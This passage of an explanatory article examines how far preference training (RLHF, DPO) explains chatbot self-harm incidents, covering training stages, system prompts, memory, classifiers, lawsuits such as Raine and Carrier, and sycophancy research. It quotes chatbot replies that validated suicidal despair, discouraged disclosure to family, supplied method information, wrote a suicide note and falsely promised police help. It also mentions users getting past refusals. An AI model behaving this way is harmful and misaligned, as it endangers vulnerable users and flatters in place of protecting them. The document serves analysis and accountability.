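# How far preference training explains chatbot self-harm incidents, and how far other causes do

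## How a chatbot's reply is produced and where harm can enter

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are language models set up to hold conversations. A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Some users tell these chatbots that they want to die. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.15 percent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Some such conversations have become public as incidents, meaning reported cases in which a chatbot's replies preceded a user's self-harm or suicide, or openly encouraged it. When a chatbot encourages self-harm, which part of the system caused it?

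The trained model is only one part of what a person talks to. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists memory, custom instructions, monitoring and policy enforcement as further layers, and each can change what appears on the screen. The usual explanation for chatbot self-harm incidents, which may be right, is that training on human approval taught the model to please. Researchers call this habit sycophancy, which means affirming the user's beliefs, feelings or self-image when accuracy or the user's welfare calls for something else.

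Suppose someone who has talked to a chatbot for weeks tells it that everyone would be better off without them. Much of the reply depends on work the developer finished months earlier.

### What training settles in advance

Developers begin with pretraining, in which they choose an enormous amount of text and adjust the model's parameters until it predicts the next word in that text well. The result is a base model, which can only continue text. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, pointed out that predicting the next word on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. A base model that received our user's message would continue it the way similar passages continue in its training data, which could mean comfort, agreement or goading.

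The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the developer trains the base model to imitate example replies to instructions. To build OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors and used about 13,000 prompts at this stage. Models can now write examples too. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a broad set of ideal responses "written by humans or existing models". The developer controls who writes the examples and under what guidelines. If the examples nearly always open by endorsing what the user has just said, the model can learn to do the same when a user expresses despair.

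Preference training then pushes the model towards replies that people, or models of people, rate higher. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the fine-tuned model writes two replies to the same prompt, perhaps one that soothes the user and one that asks whether the user is safe, and a rater picks the better one. The developer collects thousands of these choices and trains a second model, called the reward model, to predict them by giving each reply a numerical score. Developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that raters prefer one reply to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Raters should pick a reply that scores one point higher about 73 percent of the time, and one that scores two points higher about 88 percent of the time. The chatbot then writes new replies, the reward model scores them,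 and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely. A penalty keeps the chatbot close to the fine-tuned model, because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a developer can train the chatbot directly on the comparisons. For each pair, DPO raises the probability of the preferred reply and lowers that of the rejected one, relative to a frozen copy of the starting model. It makes the largest adjustments for pairs that the chatbot currently ranks the wrong way round. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the method as simpler to implement and more stable to train. The switch to DPO changes little for the self-harm question because both methods have the same goal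 and use the same human judgments. If raters favoured agreeable replies, either method could pass that bias on.

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure fitted the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than to human values at large. Chat made up only 8.4 percent of the prompts on which those contractors compared replies, so the early procedure had little to do with conversations like our user's. Companies have since widened the sources. OpenAI now combines several reward signals, which are scores that make some replies more likely. These cover, among other things, whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. In an April 2025 update, it added the thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks of ChatGPT users. Raters and users provide the judgments, but the developer decides how much weight each signal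 gets. Someone in despair may approve of a reply that confirms the despair, and a score based on approval does not distinguish that reply from one that helps.

Safety training mostly reuses these tools for a narrower purpose. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company has trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and shift into supportive language. For a later update, it drew on more than 170 clinicians, some of whom wrote ideal replies while others rated the model's replies. The clinicians agreed with one another on whether a reply was desirable only 71 to 77 percent of the time, so the standard for a good reply is itself somewhat unclear. The methods that can teach a chatbot to flatter are also among those that teach it to refuse, which makes it harder to simply blame preference training. Where safety training has gaps,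 our user may get an answer that the developer meant to prevent.

### What the product adds to the message

The trained model always receives a system prompt before the user's words. This is a set of hidden instructions from the company or app maker. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, separates "system" messages from OpenAI and "developer" messages from a firm that builds an app on the model, and notes that users may be unaware of both. (The term system prompt covers both here.) OpenAI intends its fixed rules to have the most authority, followed by its system messages, then the app maker's instructions, then the user's. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude.ai service, which include guidance on sensitive conversations.

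An instruction in the system prompt to keep every exchange cheerful would be harmless in a shopping app, but it could steer the reply to our user away from any talk of help, without any retraining. When OpenAI's April 2025 update turned out to flatter users, the company changed the system prompt on a Sunday night and began restoring the older model on Monday. OpenAI said the new prompt quickly removed much of the harm, but it published no measurements to support this.

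A persona is the character that a chatbot is told, trained or led to play. App makers often write companions and fictional characters into their system prompts, and users ask for a role in the chat itself. Developers also train personas into their models. Anthropic, for example, states in its constitution for Claude that it wants the model to be "a good, wise, and virtuous agent". A chatbot playing a devoted lover or a doomed poet may answer our user's message in character, and the reply can suit the role but fail to help the user.

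Memory is a product feature that feeds facts or text from earlier conversations into new ones. OpenAI announced it in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), and the programmer Willison (2025) quotes the company's notice that from April 10, 2025 ChatGPT could refer to all of a user's past chats. Paying users got that version first, and free accounts got a lighter one from June. The company's software selects what to carry over. Users can switch memory off, and parents can manage supported controls on a linked teen account. If our user spent the previous week describing themselves as a burden, memory could bring that description into a new chat as a settled fact about them. OpenAI has reported that memory worsened the effects of sycophancy in some cases, but that it has no evidence of a broad increase.

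With each new message, the model also receives the earlier messages in that chat. The user and the chatbot both write this history, but the company decides how to handle it when it grows too long to process. ChatGPT shortens it, favouring the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not know which parts are gone. An early mention of suicidal intent could be lost this way. The messages that remain can also cause harm, because a model tends to produce replies similar to its previous ones.

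Anthropic tested that pull by having models continue real conversations from the middle. In these conversations, users had expressed mental health struggles or thoughts of suicide or self-harm, and older Claude models had sometimes responded badly. Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately 36 percent of the time, compared with 97.2 percent on single messages with a clear risk. The gap overstates the effect of history alone, because the two test sets differ in other ways too and Anthropic built the one with real conversations to be hard. Still, a score on isolated messages is a poor guide to how a model will respond weeks into a conversation. The newer Opus 4.5 scored 91 percent on the test with real conversations, which suggests that training can weaken the pull a good deal.

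### What stands between the reply and the reader

A safeguard is any trained refusal, classifier, crisis message or human review meant to prevent harm. Refusals are trained into the model itself, while the other safeguards operate outside it. Classifiers are usually smaller models that scan a conversation for signs of danger, and the company sets the threshold at which they act. OpenAI uses them to block replies that go against its models' safety training. Anthropic has one that displays a banner with helplines when a conversation turns to suicide or self-harm.

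These parts also act on each other. Anthropic can have a classifier add instructions to Claude's system prompt mid-conversation, and OpenAI has moved sensitive conversations from one model to a safer one. A user may therefore get replies from different models within the same conversation.

OpenAI has acknowledged that its classifier sometimes let through content it should have blocked, usually because it rated the content as less severe than it was. Such a failure can be a but-for cause of harm, meaning that the harm would not have happened without it, even though the classifier did not write the reply. The reason the model produced a harmful reply can therefore differ from the reason nothing stopped it.

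Classifiers that look at one chat can miss a danger that is only apparent across several. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that the company keeps for a limited time, separately from ordinary memory. It reports that safe responses improved by 39 percent in suicide and self-harm cases that spanned several conversations. That figure comes from internal tests designed to be difficult, so it does not measure how often ChatGPT responds safely in ordinary use.

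The last stage is the interface, which the company's product staff control. It displays crisis banners, reminders to take a break, and the thumbs-up button. It can contribute to harm by keeping help out of sight or making a long session easy to prolong, though it doesn't write the replies. It also collects ratings that the company may use to train the next model, so one user's approval can slightly affect how the chatbot later answers other people.

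Harm can also enter through the user, who writes the message, may have set custom instructions or asked for a persona, and may argue with a refusal. Circumvention means getting past a safeguard, knowingly or not. OpenAI's *Model Spec* lists self-harm instructions as an example of the harm a model can do "by simply following user or developer instructions". In such cases the chatbot may have no disposition to flatter, and the failure is that it followed a request it should have refused.

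### Tendency, reply and outcome

Public argument about incidents often treats three separate questions as one. One is why a model tends to reply in a certain way. This tendency is an average over many prompts, and researchers can study it by comparing a model before and after a stage of training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for three models whose developers had released a copy from each stage. Similarly, Anthropic runs its self-harm tests without Claude's system prompt to see the model's underlying tendencies more clearly.

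A model's general tendencies may not explain a particular reply. A model with a strong tendency to flatter, for example, may have been following a persona or drawing on text remembered from earlier chats. To find out, an investigator would need the exact model version, the system prompt, the remembered text and the full conversation history, and would ideally rerun the conversation with one of these changed. This information is hard for outsiders to get. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that the sources shown under a personalised reply may not include every factor that shaped it, and that they disappear when a user shares the conversation by link.

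Courts must decide whether the reply contributed to the person's self-harm. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that the parents of a 16-year-old Californian who had killed himself sued OpenAI in August 2025 (the Raine case). Even a complete technical account of every reply would not show what the person would have done without them. Judging that takes evidence about the person's life, which clinicians, coroners and juries weigh. The dispute over preference training concerns the other two questions, why the model has the tendency and why it gave the particular reply.

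The answer affects who has to change what. Yang and colleagues observe that blaming preference training tends to make users' tastes the source of sycophancy and to move attention away from developers' decisions. That inference is not automatic, since it is developers who decide which preferences to collect and how heavily to weigh them. Five explanations compete, and more than one can hold in the same incident:

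- Preference training rewarded agreement, and the chatbot agreed with a user in despair.
- Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning had already made the model agreeable, and preference training added little.
- A system prompt, a persona, memory or a long conversation drew out a reply that the same model would not have given to the same words in a fresh chat.
- The company made product decisions for engagement or user approval, and those decisions let a risky model or a weak safeguard reach the public.
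- The user's own actions, including circumvention, produced the reply, and risks that predated the chatbot account for much of what followed.

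## The documented cases and what their records show

Choosing between these explanations requires knowing what the chatbots wrote, to whom, and with which features switched on. The Raine case has the fullest public record of these details. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their son Adam, and Edelson PC's *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc. First Amended Complaint* quotes his chats at length. The complaint gives only one side's account, and the family's lawyers chose which extracts to quote.

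### The Raine case

Adam Raine, a high school student in California, began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024. He asked about geometry, chemistry, Spanish verbs and the rules for teenage drivers. Late that autumn he started to write about loneliness and feeling nothing after his dog and grandmother died. In December he wrote that it calmed him to know he could kill himself if something went terribly wrong. ChatGPT replied that many people with anxiety "find solace in imagining an 'escape hatch'".

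The model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024. Adam had paid for a subscription since January 2025, according to the website of Edelson, the family's law firm. Memory was on by default, and he left it on. For nearly all of this period, it stored only selected details, because the version that draws on all past chats arrived the day before Adam died.

By March Adam was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT, often past two in the morning, and 67 percent of his conversations touched on mental health. The volume eventually exceeded 650 messages a day. The lawyers count 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT. That ratio, which they emphasize, can't show encouragement by itself, since a reply that urges someone to call a suicide hotline also mentions suicide. Their figures for OpenAI's moderation software are more informative. They allege that it flagged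 377 messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence, and that the weekly number rose from two or three in December to more than 20 in April. According to the family, OpenAI never stopped a conversation.

Adam told ChatGPT about four suicide attempts between March 22 and April 4. Some of its replies look reasonable. On March 10, when he said he had come close, ChatGPT called this active suicidal ideation and wrote that the part of him that hesitated "is worth listening to". After a later attempt, it warned him that he was in serious danger and suggested medical attention.

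Other replies from the same weeks did the opposite. Adam wrote that he had tried to get his mother to notice an injury and that she had said nothing. ChatGPT answered, "You're not invisible to me." On March 27, after he described a difficult talk with her, ChatGPT told him it was "okay—and honestly wise" to avoid opening up to her about this kind of pain. Minutes later he wrote that he wanted to leave something in his room so someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT asked him not to, and added, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you."

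The family also alleges that from January ChatGPT gave Adam detailed information about suicide methods. In one exchange it first refused and offered crisis resources, but Adam got past this. His parents' lawyers argue that one of ChatGPT's replies had shown him how. On April 6 he described a plan for his death, and ChatGPT responded with what the lawyers call literary appreciation.

When Adam wrote that he didn't want his parents to think they had done something wrong, ChatGPT replied, "That doesn't mean you owe them survival," and offered to help him write them a letter. The complaint gives two dates for this exchange, five days before his death and the early hours of April 10, and an outsider can't tell which is correct without the full log. Early on April 11, Adam sent ChatGPT a photograph of his preparations. It assessed them and wrote, "I know what you're asking, and I won't look away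 from it." Adam, who was 16, died within hours.

OpenAI told the fact-checking site PolitiFact that the lawsuit used "selective portions of his chats that require more context", but did not claim in that statement that the quotations were false. It gave the court the full transcripts under seal. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company's formal answer says that ChatGPT did not cause the death, that it directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had reported having suicidal thoughts years before he used it. The family's complaint partly supports this account. It includes a message in which Adam wrote that he had been suicidal since he was about 11, and in it the family acknowledges "gentle suggestions to reach out for help" among the replies.

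Both accounts of the replies can be accurate, because a chatbot exchanging hundreds of messages a day with someone can recommend help a hundred times and still write everything quoted above. OpenAI has also conceded, without referring to Adam, that its safeguards can become less reliable in long interactions.

The Raines blame several design choices: memory, humanlike manners, sycophancy, prompts that invited further conversation, and changes to OpenAI's Model Spec. The thumbs-up signal used in the flattering GPT-4o update, a commonly suspected cause, had no part in ChatGPT's replies to Adam, because OpenAI released that update on April 25, 2025, two weeks after he died. If training on approval shaped the replies, that training happened earlier.

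### Other cases

In November 2025 two legal groups, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, filed seven suits against OpenAI on the same day. Fortune (2025) reported that the suits were filed on behalf of six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. All seven suits accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. One of the four who died was Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old student from Texas. His family told the court that he had used ChatGPT for recipes and coursework until GPT-4o arrived. They said the exchanges then became intense, and he and the chatbot began to write "I love you" to each other.

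Joshua Enneking died in August 2025. According to Tech Justice Law, ChatGPT had told him that detailed statements of an imminent plan would bring in the police. On the day he died, he spent hours giving it such details. Nobody came, and his family alleges that there was no human review that would have brought in the police.

Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal, died on July 2, 2025. Her mother's suit is useful because it covers a long period. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) acknowledges that ChatGPT answered well at first. When Alice asked in March 2024 how to deal with suicidal thoughts, it told her to contact someone she trusted, call a helpline, consider therapy and make a safety plan. Its replies stayed appropriate through 2024, and in January 2025, when she mentioned wanting to hurt herself, it still encouraged her to seek human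 contact. By June 2025, it was telling her that she needed someone to sit with her in the darkness, and it wrote, "Let me be that person."

The lawyers attribute this change to OpenAI's updates, including the flattering one of April 2025. That one doesn't fit their dates very well, because their first example of the new tone is a reply of April 21, four days before OpenAI released the update, and Alice's last conversations took place two months after OpenAI had withdrawn it. They also blame other updates from the same months, and they could be right about those. But between the good replies and the bad ones, Alice had moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, OpenAI had added memory, her history with the chatbot had grown, and her life had become harder. She had also been diagnosed with borderline personality disorder during her school years. Because so much changed at once, comparing the earlier and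 later replies can't isolate the effect of training.

Michael Lines, a 34-year-old Californian who survived a suicide attempt, had a traumatic brain injury in 2013 and was diagnosed with bipolar disorder in 2024. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) describes a manic period in early 2025 in which he came to believe that he was Jesus Christ. When he wrote that he worried he was "just in a crazy delusion", GPT-4o described a powerful spiritual awakening and told him that doubt was "part of the journey". He made the attempt on March 28 while exchanging messages with the chatbot, which his lawyers say was "masquerading as God".

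The family of Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old health policy analyst who died in February 2025, chose not to sue. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, gave reporters the chat log of almost 1,800 pages, and NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* draws on it. Rottenberg mostly used ChatGPT for recipes, job applications and other everyday tasks, but she had also pasted in a popular Reddit prompt with instructions for it to act as a therapist called Harry. When she disclosed suicidal thoughts, Harry advised her to see a professional, make a safety plan and call 988, the American crisis line. It twice refused to write her suicide note. When she asked a third time, it wrote the note she left for her parents. Reiley believes that without the chatbot her daughter would have confided in people, and "she might be alive today".

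More suits followed in 2026. The family of Christian Faith Madison, a 29-year-old from Alabama, alleges that long exchanges with GPT-4o fostered delusions and wore down her mental stability. This account comes from an AI-written summary in OECD's *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Contributed to Alabama Woman's Suicide* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, so it deserves less weight than a complaint.

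The most recent case is that of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died on April 22, 2026. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) gives his parents' account. They say he had no history of mental illness and had used ChatGPT only occasionally for almost three years before he began asking it about Stoicism in January 2026. Over three months, they say, it led him towards nihilism and reinforced troubling ideas about life and death. He asked it directly about ending his life 23 days before he died, and nobody alerted his parents. They also say police investigators named the personalised philosophical discussions as a contributing factor.

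Products other than ChatGPT appear less often. In 2024 a mother sued Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, over the death of her 14-year-old son (the Setzer case). The company denied her allegations. Press reports revealed two other incidents, neither involving a death. In 2024 Google's Gemini told a student to die, and in 2025 a companion character on the app Nomi told a user to kill himself.

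| Case | Product and model | Date | Public record | Cause alleged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setzer, 14 | Character.AI, model unknown | Suit 2024 | Lawsuit and company's denial, via PolitiFact | The app's part in his death |
| Message to a student | Gemini, version unknown | 2024 | Press reports | None in court |
| Companion character | Nomi, model unknown | 2025 | Press reports | None in court |
| Rottenberg, 29 | ChatGPT, model unknown | Died February 2025 | Log of almost 1,800 pages, read by NPR | Chatbot replaced confiding in people |
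| Lines, 34 (survived) | ChatGPT, GPT-4o | Attempt March 2025, suit 2026 | Complaint with chat extracts, from Tech Justice Law | Design for engagement and dependence; confirmed delusions |
| Carrier, 24 | ChatGPT, GPT-4o | Died July 2025, suit June 2026 | Complaint with chat extracts, from Tech Justice Law | Sycophancy, memory, humanlike design, rushed testing |
| Shamblin, 23 | ChatGPT, GPT-4o | Died July 2025, suit November 2025 | Lawsuit, via PolitiFact and Fortune | Premature release of a sycophantic model |
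| Enneking | ChatGPT, GPT-4o | Died August 2025, suit November 2025 | Summary by his family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law | Defective design; promise of police help that did not exist |
| Madison, 29 | ChatGPT, GPT-4o | Suit 2026 | AI-written database entry at OECD | Engagement put before safety; fostered delusions |
| Habib, 15 | ChatGPT, model unknown | Died April 2026, suit October 2026 | Parents' account, via LBCI | Harmful ideas about death; no intervention |

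### Five kinds of failing reply

Families and journalists object to five kinds of reply: validating despair, discouraging users from telling their families, supplying information, playing a role that welcomes death, and failing to offer help or falsely promising it. These don't all have the same explanation.

Validating despair fits the definition of sycophancy most closely. When Alice Carrier wrote that there was no other way out, GPT-4o replied that if someone had told it the same things, it would probably feel as she did, that "maybe this is just the end". Lines's suit describes a related failure, in which the chatbot validated a delusion.

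Discouraging disclosure looks similar, but agreement doesn't explain it as easily. In the exchange about his mother, ChatGPT offered to help Adam Raine think through whom he might safely talk to, then gave an alternative: "Or we can keep it just here, just us." He had just written that he wanted someone to find out and stop him. A chatbot that simply went along with his latest wish would have told him to let them find out. ChatGPT may have been affirming the hurt he had expressed earlier about his mother, or continuing a role as his only confidant that had built up over months, and the extract is compatible with either explanation.

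A chatbot can supply information without flattery, because it only has to answer the question. In the Raine case, ChatGPT combined the two, following a technical answer with "Whatever's behind the curiosity, we can talk about it." Practical help with a plan, such as the note ChatGPT wrote for Rottenberg, belongs in the same category. Habib's parents allege that on the night he died, ChatGPT helped him schedule an Instagram post to appear after his death.

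The clearest example of a role that welcomes death comes from the Lines complaint. Lines wrote that he wanted to "come home" to God, and the chatbot answered, "Then come." The lawyers' opening summary leaves unclear who set up that role, which matters because a user can ask for one. CBS News' *ChatGPT served as "suicide coach" in man's death, lawsuit alleges* describes a similar case, that of Austin Gordon, a 40-year-old from Colorado who died in November 2025. His mother alleges that ChatGPT described the end of existence as peaceful and beautiful, and turned his favourite childhood book into what her suit calls a "suicide lullaby". But a persona doesn't have to welcome death. In the role of Harry, the chatbot urged Rottenberg to get professional help.

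In some cases the chatbot's reply doesn't mention help. On the day of his attempt, Lines wrote that he needed the chatbot to help him, and it responded, "I'm not going anywhere," without mentioning a crisis line. In other cases the reply mentions help, but nothing happens outside the conversation. Reuters' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter’s suicide* (2026) reported the claim that Alice Carrier disclosed suicidal thoughts more than a dozen times and that OpenAI's systems never sent a conversation to a human reviewer. The false promise that Enneking's family describes may be worse than not mentioning help, because he could have relied on it instead of calling someone. Training a chatbot to please users also doesn't easily explain that promise. Language models often invent facts about the products they run in, and the promise could be an example of this.

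A single case usually contains several of these kinds. Raine's parents allege that, within about a month, the chatbot validated his despair, discouraged disclosure, provided information about methods and failed to intervene. In Carrier's last two days, GPT-4o suggested a crisis line, and she objected that such services only call the police or hang up. The chatbot dropped its advice because of her objection, which is capitulation in the strict sense, and added that for people like her calling one "can feel downright dangerous". In the same period it also wrote "I won't help you die" and, according to the complaint itself, gave her a crisis number. The lawyers treat the refusal as a lie in light of the chatbot's other replies. A less loaded reading is that trained safety behaviour and a tendency to agree both influenced the replies, and neither consistently prevailed.

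The psychologist Ursula Whiteside, who read Rottenberg's log for NPR, saw a failure that occurs across these kinds. She thought the chatbot was responding to each request and not to the state of mind behind it. A human therapist who knew a client was having suicidal thoughts would ask about them first, whatever the client had come to discuss. Her reading would explain how the same log can contain sensible morning routines, a competent list of crisis resources and a suicide note. It doesn't require that the chatbot was seeking approval or agreeing with Rottenberg's beliefs.

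### A lopsided sample

Eight of the eleven incidents (the Raine case and those in the table) involve ChatGPT, and the plaintiffs name GPT-4o in six of those eight. The blogger Gyges says in *AI and Suicide* that GPT-4o was unusually sycophantic compared with its competitors and its successor, and was probably to blame in most of the cases against OpenAI. That may well be true, but GPT-4o was also the default model for many users of ChatGPT, by far the most popular chatbot. PolitiFact puts ChatGPT's share of all traffic to generative AI sites at about 71 percent. A model with that many users would dominate the list even if its failure rate were average.

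To tell whether a model is worse or just used more, researchers would need to know how many people in crisis talked to each model and how those conversations went. PolitiFact calculated from OpenAI's estimate that about 1.2 million users a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent. By comparison, Reuters counted 18 suits in California similar to Carrier's by June 2026. Nobody outside the companies knows how the other conversations went, including how many helped. Gyges points out that a death becomes a known case only if it reaches a court or the news, so the true number of incidents is probably higher.

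If the account given by Mathias Habib's parents is accurate, the problem did not end with GPT-4o. Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, so Habib's messages of late March and April must have gone to a different model. So far, the parents' account has reached the public mainly through the family and its lawyers.

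Some lawsuits are only loosely related to chatbot self-harm. Black Enterprise describes one about a woman who allegedly stopped taking her epilepsy medication on GPT-4o's advice, which is a dangerous reply but not a self-harm incident. Another, covered in *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025), concerns a murder-suicide in Connecticut. Counting such cases would increase GPT-4o's already dominant share but add little about how a chatbot should answer someone who says they want to die.

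The accounts are also less independent of each other than their number may make them appear. Tech Justice Law and the Social Media Victims Law Center filed the suits of November 2025 and represent Lines, Carrier's mother and Habib's parents. *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (Watwe, 2025) names the Tech Justice Law Project as co-counsel in the Raine case too. The Lines and Carrier complaints share whole passages almost word for word, including their descriptions of OpenAI's updates and motives. Their descriptions of a product built to maximise engagement are one legal theory applied twice. The chat extracts are better evidence, since they differ from case to case and OpenAI could use its own records to expose a false one.

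Even accurate extracts can mislead readers about how much of a chatbot's advice was harmful, because lawyers have little reason to quote the conversations in which it helped with homework or persuaded someone to call a friend. Rottenberg's log is the only long record among these cases that journalists and an outside psychologist have been able to read, and it contains much ordinary and even good advice alongside the failures. The sealed transcripts would show whether Adam Raine's conversations were similarly mixed.

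## The view that preference training is responsible

The usual explanation for replies like those Alice Carrier received is that preference training rewards agreement. Raters tend to favour replies that agree with the user, so a reward model trained on their choices learns to score agreement highly. The developer then trains the chatbot to earn high scores, and it agrees more often than before, even if nobody intended this. On this view, the chatbot agrees with a user in despair because raters favoured agreement in other conversations. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes a harsher version, in which chatbots "exploit quirks in the human evaluators" instead of giving better answers.

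### Where the claim comes from

Ajeya Cotra, an AI risk researcher, suggested in 2021 that training on human judgments could produce replies that appeal to evaluators but are flawed. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for this in chatbots already in public use, testing two versions of Claude, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Meta's Llama 2.

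All five adjusted their answers to suit the user. They were more positive about a poem or an argument when the user claimed to have written it. When the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer to a factual question, accuracy fell, by as much as 27 percent for Llama 2. When the user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions. GPT-4o similarly dropped its advice about a crisis line because Carrier objected.

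Every chatbot in the test had been trained on human feedback, so comparing them couldn't show whether the feedback was responsible. The researchers therefore examined the feedback itself. They took 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful reply of each pair. GPT-4 labelled the pairs on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or closer to the user's views, and a statistical model used these labels to predict the crowdworkers' choices. It predicted 71.3 percent of choices correctly on pairs that weren't used to fit it, about as accurate as a large reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was among the strongest predictors that a reply would be chosen. The effect was small, since no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness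 also raised that chance.

The team then tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. They collected 266 common misconceptions and compared the model's scores for a persuasive reply that endorsed the misconception and for replies that corrected it. The endorsement scored higher than a bare correction 95 percent of the time, but that figure is less damning than it looks because the bare correction gave no explanation and so was less informative. The endorsement usually scored lower than a correction with an explanation, though for the hardest misconceptions it still scored higher 45 percent of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also usually chose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

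Using this reward model had mixed effects. During its reinforcement learning, Claude 2 came to give more biased feedback and repeat users' mistakes more often. But some kinds of sycophancy fell when the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies from an earlier Claude. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, so Sharma and colleagues concluded that earlier training probably contributed too. They still fault the reward model, arguing that the training would have eliminated sycophancy if the reward model had strongly penalised it.

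### What optimisation does to a small bias

The mixed results leave open when training on a biased reward makes a chatbot more sycophantic and when it doesn't. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked this out mathematically. They start from the trade-off in RLHF between earning reward and staying close to the starting model. A number β sets how hard the training pushes for reward. If the training works perfectly, the result has a simple form:

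new probability of a reply ∝ starting probability × exp(β × reward)

The training multiplies each reply's starting probability by a weight that grows exponentially with its reward. It then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one.

Suppose a user writes something false and the chatbot can either agree or correct it. Agreement earns a reward of 1 and correction earns 0. The starting model agrees 40 percent of the time. At β = 1, agreement gets a weight of about 2.72 and correction a weight of 1, so the two shares become 0.40 × 2.72 = 1.09 and 0.60 × 1 = 0.60. Agreement now makes up 1.09 out of 1.69, or 64 percent. The same calculation for a model that starts at 1 percent, and for a stronger push, gives these rates:

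| Agreement before training | After training at β = 1 | After training at β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 64% | 93% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 17% |

Optimisation amplifies what the starting model already does. It multiplies the odds of agreement by the same factor in both rows, about 2.7 at β = 1 and about 20 at β = 3, but the model that rarely agreed still rarely agrees at β = 1. A model that never agreed would stay at zero. It is hard to divide the blame between stages because the 93 percent figure depends on both a starting model that often agrees and a reward that favours agreement, and a developer could lower it by fixing either. Strong optimisation can also make a rare habit fairly common, so starting with a well-behaved model doesn't fully prevent the problem.

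Preference training increases sycophancy exactly when agreement and the exponential weight have positive covariance under the starting model, meaning that they tend to rise and fall together. Among replies sampled from the model before this training, the agreeing ones must carry more weight on average than the correcting ones. When training optimizes only weakly for reward, this amounts to comparing the average rewards of the two groups, but when it optimizes strongly, a few replies with extremely high rewards can determine whether sycophancy increases or decreases.

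The reward gap comes from the raters. Shapira and colleagues show that it depends on comparisons between an agreeing reply and a correcting one, because only those can raise the score of agreeing replies relative to correcting ones, or the reverse. For each such pair, they take the logarithm of the odds that raters choose agreement, then average over all these pairs. If the raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, the learned reward favours agreement on average exactly when this number is positive. A reward model would learn the example's reward gap of 1 from raters who chose agreement 73 percent of the time. They might do so because agreement feels kinder, or because they share the user's false belief.

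The researchers tested how often real reward models have such a gap, using factual questions where the user suggests a wrong answer or objects to the chatbot's first answer. In one, the user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and adds that the answer is probably yes. For each question, they generated 64 replies with an instruction to agree with the user and 64 with an instruction to correct the user, then scored them with three public reward models trained on human comparisons. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions.

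The researchers then had a chatbot write several replies to each question and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. Choosing from more replies made the kept reply more sycophantic on questions where the reward model scored agreement higher, and more truthful on the others. The chatbot was also more sycophantic after RLHF than before.

This is good evidence that the mechanism works as described, but weaker evidence about how large the effect is in a commercial product. The reward models scored correction higher on most questions, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that some of the measured gap may reflect higher scores for the warmer tone of replies written under instructions to agree. The questions were also mostly trivia, and a rater who accepts a mistake about muscle may react very differently to a reply that endorses suicide.

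The same paper proposes a remedy: subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with something false. In the worked example, a penalty of 1 would cancel the effect exactly. The remedy depends on software that can recognise agreement, and the researchers point out that soft endorsement is hard to tell from neutrality. That difficulty would be serious with a user in despair, because a chatbot should respond with sympathy but without endorsing the user's conclusion.

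### How strong the raters' bias is

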